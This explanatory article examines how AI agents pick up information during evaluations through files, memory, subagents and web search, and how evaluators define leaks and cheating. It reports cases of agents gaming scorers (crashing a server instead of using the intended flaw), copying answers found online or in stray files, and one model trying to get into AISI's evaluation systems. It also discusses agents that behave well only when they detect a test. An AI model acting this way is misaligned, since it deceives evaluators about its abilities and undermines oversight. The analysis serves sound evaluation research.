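# How memory, subagents and tools let AI agents gain information during an evaluation

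## What an agent knows at each step of a test

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and deciding for itself what to do next. Companies, governments and researchers test agents by setting them tasks and scoring the results. An agent can keep collecting information throughout the test, unlike a candidate in a written exam, who has only the question paper and their memory. It opens files, searches the web, reads notes from earlier work and receives reports from other agents that it has assigned parts of the task. Much of this collecting is the skill being tested, but some of it can turn up the answer itself, in which case a high score may not reflect the ability the evaluator meant to measure.

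### The parts of an agent evaluation

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines useful terms for describing a test. A task is a single test problem with defined inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at it is a trial, and evaluators run several because a model's output varies between runs. The trajectory is the complete record of a trial: the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. A scorer, which Anthropic calls a grader, is the logic that assigns a mark to a trial. Some scorers examine the trajectory, but many check only the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent has finished. An agent asked to book a flight may say it has done so, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

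The agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. Its context window is the amount of text it can take in at one time, and its context is the text currently in that window. The harness is the software around the model, which supplies its prompt, tools, memory and subagents and records what it does. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, argues that a harness needs four things: a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, some management of what enters and leaves the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying it. Persistent memory and subagents are optional under this definition. Persistent memory keeps information outside the context for later steps or sessions. Subagents are separate runs of a model that each have their own context, do part of the task and report back.

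A score therefore measures a model and a harness together. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, changing only the harness within each comparison. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the share of general tasks that GLM-5.3 completed for full credit varied by 13.5 percentage points across harnesses.

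### What the context holds and what the agent can still reach

The usual notation comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, an early method for making language models alternate between reasoning and acting. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. Its context is everything so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The agent chooses its action using a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which gives each possible action a probability based on the context. The first observation is the task prompt. Yao and colleagues also count a thought as an action, but one that only adds to the context and doesn't change the environment or produce an observation. An agent can therefore draw conclusions by thinking, but it has to act on the environment to get facts from outside.

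Real harnesses rarely pass the whole history to the model. For their medical tests, Wang and colleagues use a wider state $s_t$ that contains the history, the files, the current plan, the environment and the remaining budget. The harness builds the context $c_t = C_h(s_t)$ from this state, and the model acts on $c_t$ alone. A file on disk has no effect on the next action until its name or some of its content enters the context.

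This suggests defining an agent's *information state* at step $t$ of a test as everything it can use to choose its next action. It has two parts, $I_t = (c_t, R_t)$, where $c_t$ is the context and $R_t$ is what the agent could still bring into the context with its available actions and remaining budget, such as a file it has not opened, a saved note it has not retrieved, or a web page it has not visited. Opening the file moves its text from $R_t$ to $c_t$. A file behind a barrier that the agent cannot pass is in neither part. The definition also excludes what the model learned in training, because that is stored in the model's weights and normally doesn't change during the test.

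An agent can have access to the information it needs and still fail to answer correctly. One group of tasks in the medical study consists of questions about a patient whose history runs to between 70 and 100 recorded sessions, stored as files and too long for the context window. Every harness gave the model the same files, so the relevant session was always available. Yet the model Gemma4-26B answered 49% of the questions correctly under a harness called ZeroClaw and 77% under Codex. Retrieval may not explain the whole gap, because harnesses in the study usually differed more in how often they produced any answer than in how good the answers were.

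In a cleaner demonstration, *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) had agents store values and recall them later, while the harness kept only the most recent records available and blocked any recovery of the others. On recall steps whose value was no longer available, accuracy averaged 11.3%. Restoring the missing value raised accuracy to 100% for all four models. Adding an irrelevant value of the same length gave 0%, so the extra text did not explain the improvement. The result is also a warning for evaluators, because a single value that the agent was never supposed to have can turn a likely failure into a success.

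The context can also shrink. Many harnesses summarise older parts of the history when the window fills up, so a detail the agent read at step 3 may be gone by step 40. If the source is still on the disk, the detail is reachable, but the agent has to read it again.

### One coding task in five steps

Mehrotra and colleagues use a timezone bug to illustrate the information that a task requires. Their agent has explored some code and now only has to name the file that needs editing and say whether the repaired function should return an "aware" date and time, which includes its timezone, or a "naive" one, which does not. Six histories of exploration lead to four possible pairs of answers. To finish correctly, the agent needs to remember only the pair that applies, which takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

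Two bits is very little information, and an agent can get it in many ways. Suppose an agent has to fix this sort of bug in a calendar program. The prompt contains a user's complaint that reminders come at the wrong hour. The agent can read files, search the web, consult a folder of saved notes and start a subagent. When it submits its fix, the scorer runs tests that the agent cannot read.

| Step | Context before the action | Action | What the observation adds | Still only reachable |
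|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complaint, instructions, list of tools | Open the file that handles dates | A function that returns a naive time | Other files, saved notes, the web |
| 2 | The above and the function | Search the web for the date library's manual | Five addresses with short extracts, one of which warns against mixing the two kinds of time | The full text of the five pages |
| 3 | The above and the extracts | Read the saved note on this program | A line from an earlier session: the calendar code expects aware times | Other saved notes |
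| 4 | The above and the note | Ask a subagent to find all code that calls the function | A three-line report that names two places | The fourteen files that the subagent opened |
| 5 | The above and the report | Change the function and submit | Nothing further | No longer matters |

At step 5 the agent chooses its action based on $c_5 = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, o_3, a_3, o_4, a_4, o_5)$. The model's weights are the same as at step 1. If the agent had submitted at step 1, it would probably have failed, because the complaint doesn't indicate which kind of time the rest of the program expects.

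*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides web search into queries, which return a ranked list of addresses with short extracts, and visits, which open a page and read it. At step 2, our agent made only a query. It now holds five extracts and can open any of the five pages behind them with one action, whereas before it would have had to think of a good query first. Reach is therefore a matter of degree, and an agent with two actions left in its budget can reach much less than one with two hundred, even if their permissions are identical.

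The memory read at step 3 differs in that a person, or an earlier run of the agent, wrote the line before the test began. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually build and evaluate agents as episodic systems, which drop whatever they learned once a task ends. Two trials of the same task then start from the same information state. With persistent memory they may start from different states, so the same prompt can amount to a different test for an agent that has the note than for one that lacks it.

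At step 4 the agent gained a conclusion without the evidence for it. The subagent read fourteen files in its own context and returned three lines. If it misread a file, the first agent won't know unless it checks. The report also doesn't show where else the subagent looked. *AgentLeak* (2026), a privacy benchmark for multi-agent systems, counts both messages between agents and the agents' memory as pathways separate from the final output, which is what safety checks mostly examine. Similarly, a reviewer of a test who has only the first agent's trajectory can see the three lines but not the much longer search behind them.

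### Closed-book tests and contaminated training data

In older tests of language models, the model receives no new information after the prompt. HellaSwag, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* uses to introduce the institute's evaluation software, gives the model the beginning of an everyday scene and asks it to pick one of four possible continuations. The prompt fixes the information state. The context is $c_1 = (o_1)$, $R_1$ is empty, and the only action is the answer. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats this as the degenerate case of an agent, one that may call its model once and do nothing else. The model may reason at length before it answers, but this only adds its own reasoning to the context, not new facts from outside.

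A small addition can let a model gain information during such a test. Another example in the institute's tutorial asks for the capital of Australia and lets the model request a hint, which rules out Sydney and Melbourne and gives the first letter. The hint is available from the start but enters the context only if the model asks for it. If one model answers "Canberra" after seeing the hint and another answers it without the hint, a scorer that compares the last word with the answer key gives them the same mark.

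More information does not always raise an agent's score. When Yao and colleagues gave a 2022 model a simple Wikipedia lookup tool, its accuracy at checking factual claims rose from 56.3% with reasoning alone to 60.9%. On questions that required facts from several articles, its accuracy fell from 29.4% to 27.4%, and in a sample of its failures that they checked by hand, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. Recent agents, which developers have trained to search, show much larger gains. In a study of deep research agents by Wang and colleagues, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 72.5% on a large set of medical exam questions without web search and 87.3% with it. That gain cannot all be credited to research skill, because some of the pages the agent found contained the exam questions and their answers.

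A closed-book test can also be contaminated, because a model trained on its questions and answers may recall what it is meant to work out. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, warns that such a model may score higher than it would on unseen data. The document separately describes models that, during an evaluation, search for benchmark answers online or find solution files left in the testing environment. In the notation above, training contamination changes the policy $\pi$ before the first observation, whereas information gained during the test changes $c_t$ but not $\pi$.

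Measures that keep a model from memorising answers in training may not stop an agent from finding them during the test, or vice versa. Keeping the test questions private reduces the risk that they end up in training data, but it does not remove a solution file from the machine on which the agent is working. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from searching for the answers, but has no effect on a model that has memorised them. A model that finished training last year cannot have memorised the solution to a task written last week, but an agent with a browser may find it if the task's author published it the same day.

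Information an agent picks up during a test also leaves a different mark in the record from information it learned in training. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to make models forget things, places one fact, an invented person's date of birth, in the model's weights, in the prompt or in a database. A date retrieved from the database appears in the trajectory as the result of a tool call, right after the request, while a date recalled from the weights appears in the model's own reasoning with no observation before it. Evaluators who keep full trajectories therefore have a fair chance of finding where an agent picked something up during a test, but they can seldom find where it learned something in training.

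But knowing where a piece of information entered the context does not settle whether the agent should have had it. In the calendar example, the web search could instead return the developers' published repair of the same bug. The saved note could come from an earlier attempt at the same task and record what worked. The subagent could find the repair in a later version of the code that someone left on the machine. In each case, an observation would join the context exactly as before, and the hidden tests would pass. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call a pass unearned when it does not reflect the capability that the task was built to test, and most people would probably call all three of these passes unearned.

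A rule against finding hidden answers would be too simple, because finding one is sometimes the whole task. In the capture-the-flag exercise in UK AISI's tutorial, for example, the agent searches a computer for a secret string of characters. Evaluators who want to know how well an agent searches, remembers and delegates also can't forbid all of these, so they have to decide which of the things it learns during a test belong to the ability they want to measure. Some evaluators set these limits in advance. *HippoCamp* (2026), which tests agents on the contents of a personal computer, lets them use that computer's own files but not the public web or any hidden metadata.

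## When information gained during a test counts as a leak

Evaluators test an agent to support a claim about it, and that claim determines what the agent may fairly learn during the test. Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent can fix bugs that nobody has fixed before. The agent should be able to get the program's code, the library's manual and users' complaints, since all of these would exist before anyone had fixed the bug. It should not have access to the fix that the developers later published. *Admissible information* is information that the evaluator intends the agent to be able to obtain during the task. A *leak* is inadmissible information that reaches the agent during the test.

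The list of admissible information depends on the claim being tested. If the company wants an agent to keep its software free of known bugs, looking up published repairs is part of the job, and a test that forbids it would measure the wrong thing. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, apply similar reasoning to the order in which a harness lists an agent's tools. That order is irrelevant to a claim about an agent with a certain set of tools, but it matters to a claim about a product that always lists them in one order. They ask evaluators to declare before the runs which details the claim ignores. Evaluators would do well to declare admissible information in advance too, because anyone who writes the list after seeing the scores can choose one that favours them.

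An answer key in a file that the agent could open is an open channel, but it becomes a leak only when the agent reads the file and the key enters its context. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It tells AI reviewers to check whether the prompt or the environment contains answers that the agent should have worked out, and exposure can count as a violation even if the model ignores what it has seen. That standard makes sense for finding faulty tasks, but to judge a particular score, an evaluator also has to know whether the information reached the agent and what the agent did with it.

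### What CAISI and AISI mean by cheating

Two government bodies have published relevant definitions, and both use the word "cheating". *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators have implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. It divides cheating into solution contamination and grader gaming.

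In solution contamination, an agent solves a task using information that the evaluator didn't intend it to have and that the realistic setting wouldn't offer. This is close to a leak as defined above, except that the agent must also use the information to solve the task. In grader gaming, an agent submits something that scores well without doing the intended work, which may not require a leak. In one of CAISI's tests, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. It had no leaked information, but it passed by overwhelming the server with data instead, because the scorer checked only whether the server was down.

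*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. The definition includes failed attempts and doesn't necessarily imply deceptive intent. During one test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This attempt was cheating, but AISI reports that no information leaked.

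CAISI's and AISI's definitions can differ when an agent finds an answer by accident. CAISI discovered that agents had found the secret string for a capture-the-flag exercise in a configuration file, where someone had included it by mistake. Suppose an agent looks through its working folder, as it would in any such exercise, opens this file and sees the string. CAISI classes this as solution contamination whatever the agent understood. CAISI's *Background* to the post explains that validity depends on whether the evaluator's intent was violated. It is unclear whether AISI's wording covers the case. Opening a file in the working folder probably breaks no rule, and the agent wasn't looking for a shortcut. Submitting the string was arguably a shortcut, though the instructions were to find a secret string and submit it.

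The table applies the definitions, as worded, to this case and three others.

| What happens | CAISI | AISI | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the answer by accident and submits it | Solution contamination | Doubtful | Yes |
| The agent searches for the answer against the rules and finds nothing | Unsuccessful cheating | Cheating | No |
| The agent crashes the server without using the required flaw | Grader gaming | Cheating, if this breaks the rules or exceeds the scope | No |
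| The agent sees the answer by accident but solves the task without it | Not solution contamination | Not cheating | Yes, but without effect |

The disagreement is mostly about purpose. AISI wants to know whether people can trust an agent to do what they intended, as well as whether they can trust its score. Whether the agent broke a rule matters a great deal for trust in the agent but very little for trust in the score, because an answer found by accident raises the score as much as one found by breaking a rule. An evaluator who relied on AISI's definition alone could clear an agent of cheating and still publish a score that is too high.

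CAISI's approach has its own weakness, because it depends on an intention that the evaluator may never have written down. CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its prompts for one set of capture-the-flag tasks did not forbid models from looking up the secret strings online. A model that looked them up spoiled the measurement, but it's hard to say that it disobeyed an instruction.

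### Answers, scorers and the fact of being tested

The most obvious leak is the answer itself. Part of the answer can be enough, as with the timezone bug, but it can be hard to distinguish from legitimate help. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* allows an agent to read reference code that the task requires, but counts it as a violation if the code directly provides an answer that the agent should derive.

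An agent can also learn how the scorer works. AISI lists probing the evaluation software for the solution as a common kind of cheating. Knowledge of the scorer is useful even to an agent that never finds the solution. If an agent learns that the hidden tests for the calendar program check only two dates, it can write code that gives the right result on those dates and leaves the bug in place. This would be both a leak and grader gaming, so CAISI's two categories can overlap. Some knowledge of the scorer is usually admissible, since an agent has to know what counts as success and programmers normally have some tests they can run. The evaluator has to decide which tests to show the agent.

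Finally, an agent can learn that it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) treats this as a leak and measures it with mutual information, a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the regime, either evaluation or real use, and let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the trajectory. The leakage is

$$I(\mathcal{Z};\mathcal{R}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{R}}\left[D_{KL}\left(P(\mathcal{Z}\mid\mathcal{R}) \,\|\, P(\mathcal{Z})\right)\right]$$

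where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the trajectories typical of one regime differ from the mixture of both. If the two regimes are equally likely beforehand, the leakage is 0 bits when nothing distinguishes them and 1 bit when the agent could always tell which one it is in. With anything above zero, an agent can in principle behave well under test and differently afterwards. The paper measures the possible damage as the gap between the agent's expected loss in the two regimes, with loss standing for whatever harm the evaluator cares about.

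Whether an agent's knowledge that it is being tested counts as a leak also depends on the claim being tested. An agent that has to repair a bug gains little from knowing that the bug is part of a test, although it might guess that someone has published a solution. If the claim is that an agent won't delete files without permission when nobody is checking, the same knowledge can make a good result worthless as evidence.

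### Confinement and noninterference

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its work, but the customer wants to be sure that it can't pass the data on to the program's owner. An evaluator is concerned with information getting into an agent rather than out of a program, but the paths are much the same.

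Lampson began with the rule that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A memoryless program that called no other program would be safe, but he considered such isolation impractical. He therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs if each was either trusted or also confined. These rules fit agents well, since persistent memory makes an agent no longer memoryless and tools end its isolation. The condition on calls applies to subagents. If an evaluator denies an agent a browser but lets it start a subagent that has one, the agent isn't confined.

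He also sorted the paths by which data escape into three kinds. Storage is anything one program can write and another can read later. Legitimate channels are meant to carry some information but can carry more. His example is the bill for the service, whose amount could encode the customer's data. Covert channels, such as a program's effect on the machine's speed, are not meant to carry information at all. In an agent test, a shared folder of notes is storage, and a search tool is a legitimate channel that may return the repair along with the manual. The time a scorer takes to reject a wrong guess could be a covert channel.

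Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He suggested limiting how much information covert channels can carry as an easier alternative to blocking them. That may not help an evaluator much when two bits can decide the outcome of a task.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security by its effects, so that the definition itself requires no list of paths. They model a system as a machine that receives a sequence $w$ of commands from its users. Let $\mathrm{view}_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees after that sequence, and let $p_G(w)$ be the same sequence without the commands of a group $G$. Then $G$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ if, for every sequence $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$,

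$$\mathrm{view}_u(w) = \mathrm{view}_u(p_G(w))$$

*Noninterference* means that the second group would see exactly the same thing if the first group had done nothing. The definition applies whether information would travel through a file, a message or the speed of the machine.

For an agent test, it is more convenient to change the protected information than to delete someone's commands. *AgentSecBench* (2026) describes noninterference in this form, as the question of whether varying a protected input can affect an observable output. Write $x$ for the protected information, $e$ for everything else about the test and $a$ for the agent's sequence of actions. The protected information has no influence on the agent if, for every alternative $x'$,

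$$P(a \mid x, e) = P(a \mid x', e)$$

Protected information has leaked if changing it, and nothing else, would change how the agent behaves. The comparison has to use the agent's behaviour rather than its score, because changing the answer key can change the score of an agent that has never seen it, as the scorer then marks the same submission against a different answer.

This test must be refined for tasks in which the agent is supposed to discover the protected information. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an honest agent breaks into the target machine and submits the string it finds there. If the evaluator changed the string everywhere, an honest agent would submit the new one, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the string had leaked. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, worked out how to handle systems in which information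 may pass from one part to another only through an approved component. The evaluator can apply the same idea by changing only the stray copy in the configuration file. An agent that submits the altered string must have taken it from that file, while one that did the exercise properly will submit the original.

Models also behave differently from run to run, so a difference between two runs may be due to chance. Bounite and Iklassov point out that two runs are enough to detect interference on a system with no randomness, while on a random one the evaluator must compare how often each outcome occurs. In their example, a case succeeds with probability 0.5 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The results of one run from each condition will differ half of the time ($0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$), but so will the results of two runs from the first condition, so the evaluator can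 detect the difference only by comparing success rates over many runs.

Keeping everything else the same is difficult. Bounite and Iklassov ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B twice on 400 security test cases, changing only a random seed that affected the order of the agent's tools. This changed 59 verdicts, on a system that gave identical results when nothing was changed. An evaluator who replaces an answer and accidentally reorders some files may therefore see new behaviour that is unrelated to a leak. It would be sensible to make an irrelevant change as well and measure its effect.

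Evaluators can't change some protected information. If the question is which city is the capital of Australia, they can't make it Melbourne while leaving the rest of the world as it is. Editing one web page would only make it contradict other pages. Evaluators can avoid this by inventing the facts, as *K-Bench* does, but then they are no longer testing research on the real web. They can also block the suspicious page and see whether the score falls, although the page may have contained admissible information too. The fact that the agent is being tested is also hard to change on its own, because real use differs from a test in many other ways.

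Goguen and Meseguer also excluded from their approach the problem of users inferring unauthorised information from information they are authorised to have. That would be a serious omission in most computer systems, but in a test, the ability to work out a hidden answer from permitted evidence is usually what the evaluator wants to measure.

### Hard cases

Suppose an evaluator writes a question based on a newspaper article, and an agent finds the article on the web. If the claim being tested is that the agent can find published facts, the article is admissible because finding it is the task. But the article is a leak if the claim is that the agent can piece together an answer from court records and company accounts, because a journalist has already done that work. A page that reprints the question with its answer would be inadmissible under almost any claim about research, since nobody with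 a new question could find such a page.

In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bugs in public software, an agent can obtain the repair by installing a newer version of the library it has been asked to fix. CAISI found an agent doing this in its logs. A programmer who met the bug when it was new could not have installed that version, so the repaired function is inadmissible in a test of whether an agent can fix new bugs. Installing a newer version is often ordinary maintenance, though, and is not a leak by itself. If the agent installs the package because another program needs it and never looks at the function, it has access to the repair but hasn't seen it.

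Notes from earlier tasks are harder to classify, because the same folder can hold both admissible information and leaks. A note that the calendar code expects times with a timezone records something any programmer on the project would know. It's admissible if the claim is about an agent that has worked on the program for some time, but not if it's about an agent new to the program. A note that records the successful repair from an earlier attempt at the same task is a leak in both cases. Even a test of whether agents learn from experience should probably exclude that note or use a different task, because otherwise the agent only has to copy the repair.

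When a question asks what someone could have known at a past date, an agent may answer it using later evidence. Flynt (2026) gives an example in *GroundEval*, a framework for checking which evidence an agent used. The agent is asked whether Morgan could have known that the customer Acme was likely to leave, based only on what Morgan had access to on March 5. It finds a report dated March 12 that identifies Acme as a risk, and answers yes. Even if yes is correct, the report can't support it, because Morgan could not have read it by March 5. Flynt calls an answer "state-invalid correct" if it is right but rests on evidence from outside the question's limits on time or access. Another example is a correct answer based on a different user's saved memory.

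GroundEval checks the agent's recorded tool calls against these limits and gives one score for the answer and another for the path to it. It then reduces the weighted total according to the rate of violations $v$:

$$S_{\mathrm{adj}} = (w_a S_{\mathrm{answer}} + w_t S_{\mathrm{traj}})(1-v)^2$$

For questions about what someone could have known, the answer has a weight of 0.4 and the path a weight of 0.6. Flynt tested the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the records of a simulated company. On these questions, it scored 0.214 for answers and 0.637 for paths, for a weighted score of 0.468. Adjusting for its 12.4% violation rate lowered the score to 0.359.

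The rules are clear, but there is little evidence of how much they matter. Flynt suggests that failures of this type are common. However, the agent's answer was wrong in all three of his worked examples, so none shows a correct answer based on invalid evidence. The study covers one model and 96 questions.

Applying Morgan's limits to the agent also creates a problem. A human investigator might open the March 12 report, notice its date and correctly conclude that Morgan could not have used it, but GroundEval would count opening the report as a violation. Evaluators should therefore decide whether a limit applies to everything the agent reads or only to the evidence it bases its answer on.

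### Broad access and the meaning of a score

Rules against leaks can be too strict. People at work use the web, keep notes and ask colleagues, and an agent barred from all of this could look much less capable than it would be in use. CAISI acknowledges that some tasks require full internet access, and that for others it may be the most realistic way to measure the limit of a model's abilities. In its cybersecurity tests, agents legitimately consulted software manuals and a public database of factored numbers. CAISI used to bar agents from looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, but decided that this rule was too broad because human researchers often download a program's source code to inspect it. The new rule allows agents to look up the source code but not published analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it.

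There is a good argument for running some tests with full access, even to published solutions, because agents can use those solutions in the real world too. A customer with a broken calendar doesn't care whether the agent invented the repair or found it, and would probably rather pay for a two-minute search than an hour of original work. But the score then measures how well the agent can find or produce repairs for bugs, many of which already have a published one. An evaluator who allows full access has to make this clear, and shouldn't present the score as evidence that the agent can solve new problems, such as a bug that appeared this morning.

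Broad access also complicates comparisons between models. If the rules don't cover published solutions, one model may look them up while another doesn't because it assumes it is meant to solve the problem itself. CAISI notes that loopholes in effect penalise models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions. Differences in access can also complicate comparisons between laboratories. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It had found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation, and learned of the difference by reading transcripts the other evaluators had posted. A reader comparing the scores could not easily have known that they supported different claims.

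## Web search that returns the test's own answers

Researchers often publish a benchmark's questions and answers so that others can repeat their results. People then copy the questions into flashcard sites, forums and papers. An agent with web access can therefore come across the answers during the test. *Search-time contamination* occurs when a web search returns the test question, its context or its answer.

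### From query to copied answer

Suppose a benchmark question describes a patient's age, symptoms and blood results and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The agent searches the web, perhaps using some of the question's wording. A page that reprints the question will match that query very well, so it may appear in the results next to ordinary medical articles. The short extract shown with the result may already contain the answer. If the agent opens the page, both the question and its answer enter the context, and the agent can submit the answer without working out the diagnosis.

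Deep research agents search the web over many steps and combine what they find. Wang and colleagues show one such agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, finding the correct option on Chegg, a homework-help site, then dropping its earlier reasoning and giving that option as its answer. Some sites list the options in a different order from the benchmark, so an agent that copies the answer may pick the wrong option at first and correct itself a turn or two later.

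An agent with a command line can reach the same pages without a search tool. An agent that splits the search among subagents may visit many more of them.

### How often agents found the answers on Hugging Face

The first formal account was *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), by Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the company Scale AI. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that each agent answered four times. They logged every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if a source's address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. Hugging Face is a website where researchers share models and datasets.

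The agents retrieved such a source for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA attempts. The paper's summary figure of about 3% is therefore close to the HLE rate but well above the SimpleQA rate. The official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face have restricted access, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. Some of these users had also removed the "canary string", a marker that lets developers recognise a benchmark and keep it out of training data.

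On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was over 20 percentage points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on an agent's total HLE score is roughly $0.034 \times 15 \approx 0.5$ points. That is well below the 2.2-point gap between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which the paper cites as an example of how close leading models' scores can be.

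The total effect could be larger, because the detector misses copies on other websites and copies whose address doesn't name the benchmark. An agent that can't open one copy may find another, so the measured drop may be too small. In another run, Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than usual, so later pages had probably helped, though some of those pages may have contained legitimate evidence. The rate depends heavily on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

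### Three grades of contamination

Wang and colleagues distinguish three grades of leakage, because a Hugging Face address in the search results doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer. In *benchmark metadata leakage*, the results include an address that points to a benchmark or to a site that hosts exam questions. In *question-context leakage*, the agent retrieves the question's wording or the text behind it, but not the answer. In *explicit answer leakage*, the agent retrieves the question together with its correct answer. Metadata leakage often doesn't count as a leak in the sense used here, because the agent has learned only where it could look.

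Each grade has its own detector. For metadata, a program compares web addresses with a list of patterns that includes Hugging Face, GitHub, the flashcard site Quizlet and the benchmarks' names. The list also includes the words "question" and "test", so a page about a blood test could match. The list misses some sites, according to the paper, and it probably also flags many harmless ones.

For question context, the detector finds the longest unbroken stretch of text that the question $q$ shares with the retrieved content $d$ and divides its length by the length of the question:

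$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(q,d)|}{|q|}$$

A value near 1 means the page reprints almost the whole question. If the question's author reworded a source article, that article would score low, even though it fits the definition of question-context leakage.

The model DeepSeek V4 Pro detects explicit answers by reading the content alongside the question and the correct answer. It reports a leak only if the content repeats long passages of the question word for word and pairs them with that answer. A similar case with a different patient doesn't count. The researchers checked this detector by hand. On 160 questions from the benchmark Medbullets, all the leaks it reported were real (100% precision), and it found 83.3% of the real leaks (recall). The recall figure is based on at most twelve leaks, because the detector reported only ten on the entire benchmark. On MedQA, precision was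 about 95%, and the researchers did not measure recall. They give neither figure for the other two detectors.

In the main experiment, Tongyi DeepResearch answered six sets of medical and biological questions, with and without web search. The last two columns of the table combine subgroups that the paper lists separately.

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Questions with an explicit answer leak | Accuracy on those questions |
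|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 (2.7%) | 97% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 (7.7%) | 98% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 (24.3%) | 95% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 (0.9%) | 74% |
| HLE, checked subset | 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 (2.0%) | 100% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 (3.0%) | 89% |

Once the agent had retrieved an answer, its accuracy on MedXpertQA was 74%, far above its usual accuracy on that benchmark. This result and the one for Medbullets contradict Wang and colleagues' claim that accuracy exceeds 95% after the agent retrieves an answer, however hard the benchmark. The table suggests that leaks explain much more of the benefit from search on some benchmarks than on others. Search added 12 points on MedXpertQA, and the 23 detected leaks can account for at most one of them. It added 15 points on MedMCQA,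 where the agent found the answer to almost a quarter of the questions.

### Are leaked questions equally hard?

The paper's main claim is that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. The figure seems to come from HLE, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the 77 questions with no suspicious addresses. The comparison is valid only if questions with and without suspicious addresses are equally hard.

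There are good reasons to doubt this. Only three of the 149 questions had an explicit answer leak, which could add at most two points to the score. The rest of the difference comes from questions where the agent saw a suspicious address but the detector found no answer. The four-point difference also amounts to only six questions, so it could easily be due to chance.

The same subtraction gives absurd results on MedQA and MedMCQA, where it implies that contamination lowered the agent's scores. The agent scored 1.5 and 2.9 points higher, respectively, on questions without a suspicious address than on the full sets. A more likely explanation is that the agent searches more when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to come across such an address.

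It makes more sense to exclude only the questions whose answers were explicitly leaked. Based on the paper's subgroup figures, this lowers accuracy on MedMCQA from about 87% to about 85%. This estimate assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the others. If they are harder, the agent would have got more of them wrong without help, and the leaks inflated accuracy by more than this estimate. One sign that they may be harder is that the agent got only 61.7% right when it found a MedMCQA question's wording but no answer, perhaps because it tends to search for the exact wording when it is stuck.

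Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing answers within each question. They recorded the agent's tentative answer at the turn when a leak occurred and again one turn later. After explicit answer leaks, accuracy rose from 8% to 90% on MedQA and from 19% to 79% on MedMCQA. These increases somewhat overstate the effect because a turn with no tentative answer counts as wrong.

They also used a Cox model, a method from medical statistics for studying how soon an event happens. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer. Its rate at turn $t$, among attempts that have not yet produced one, is

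$$h(t) = h_0(t)\exp\left(\beta_1x_1(t)+\beta_2x_2(t)+\beta_3x_3(t)\right)$$

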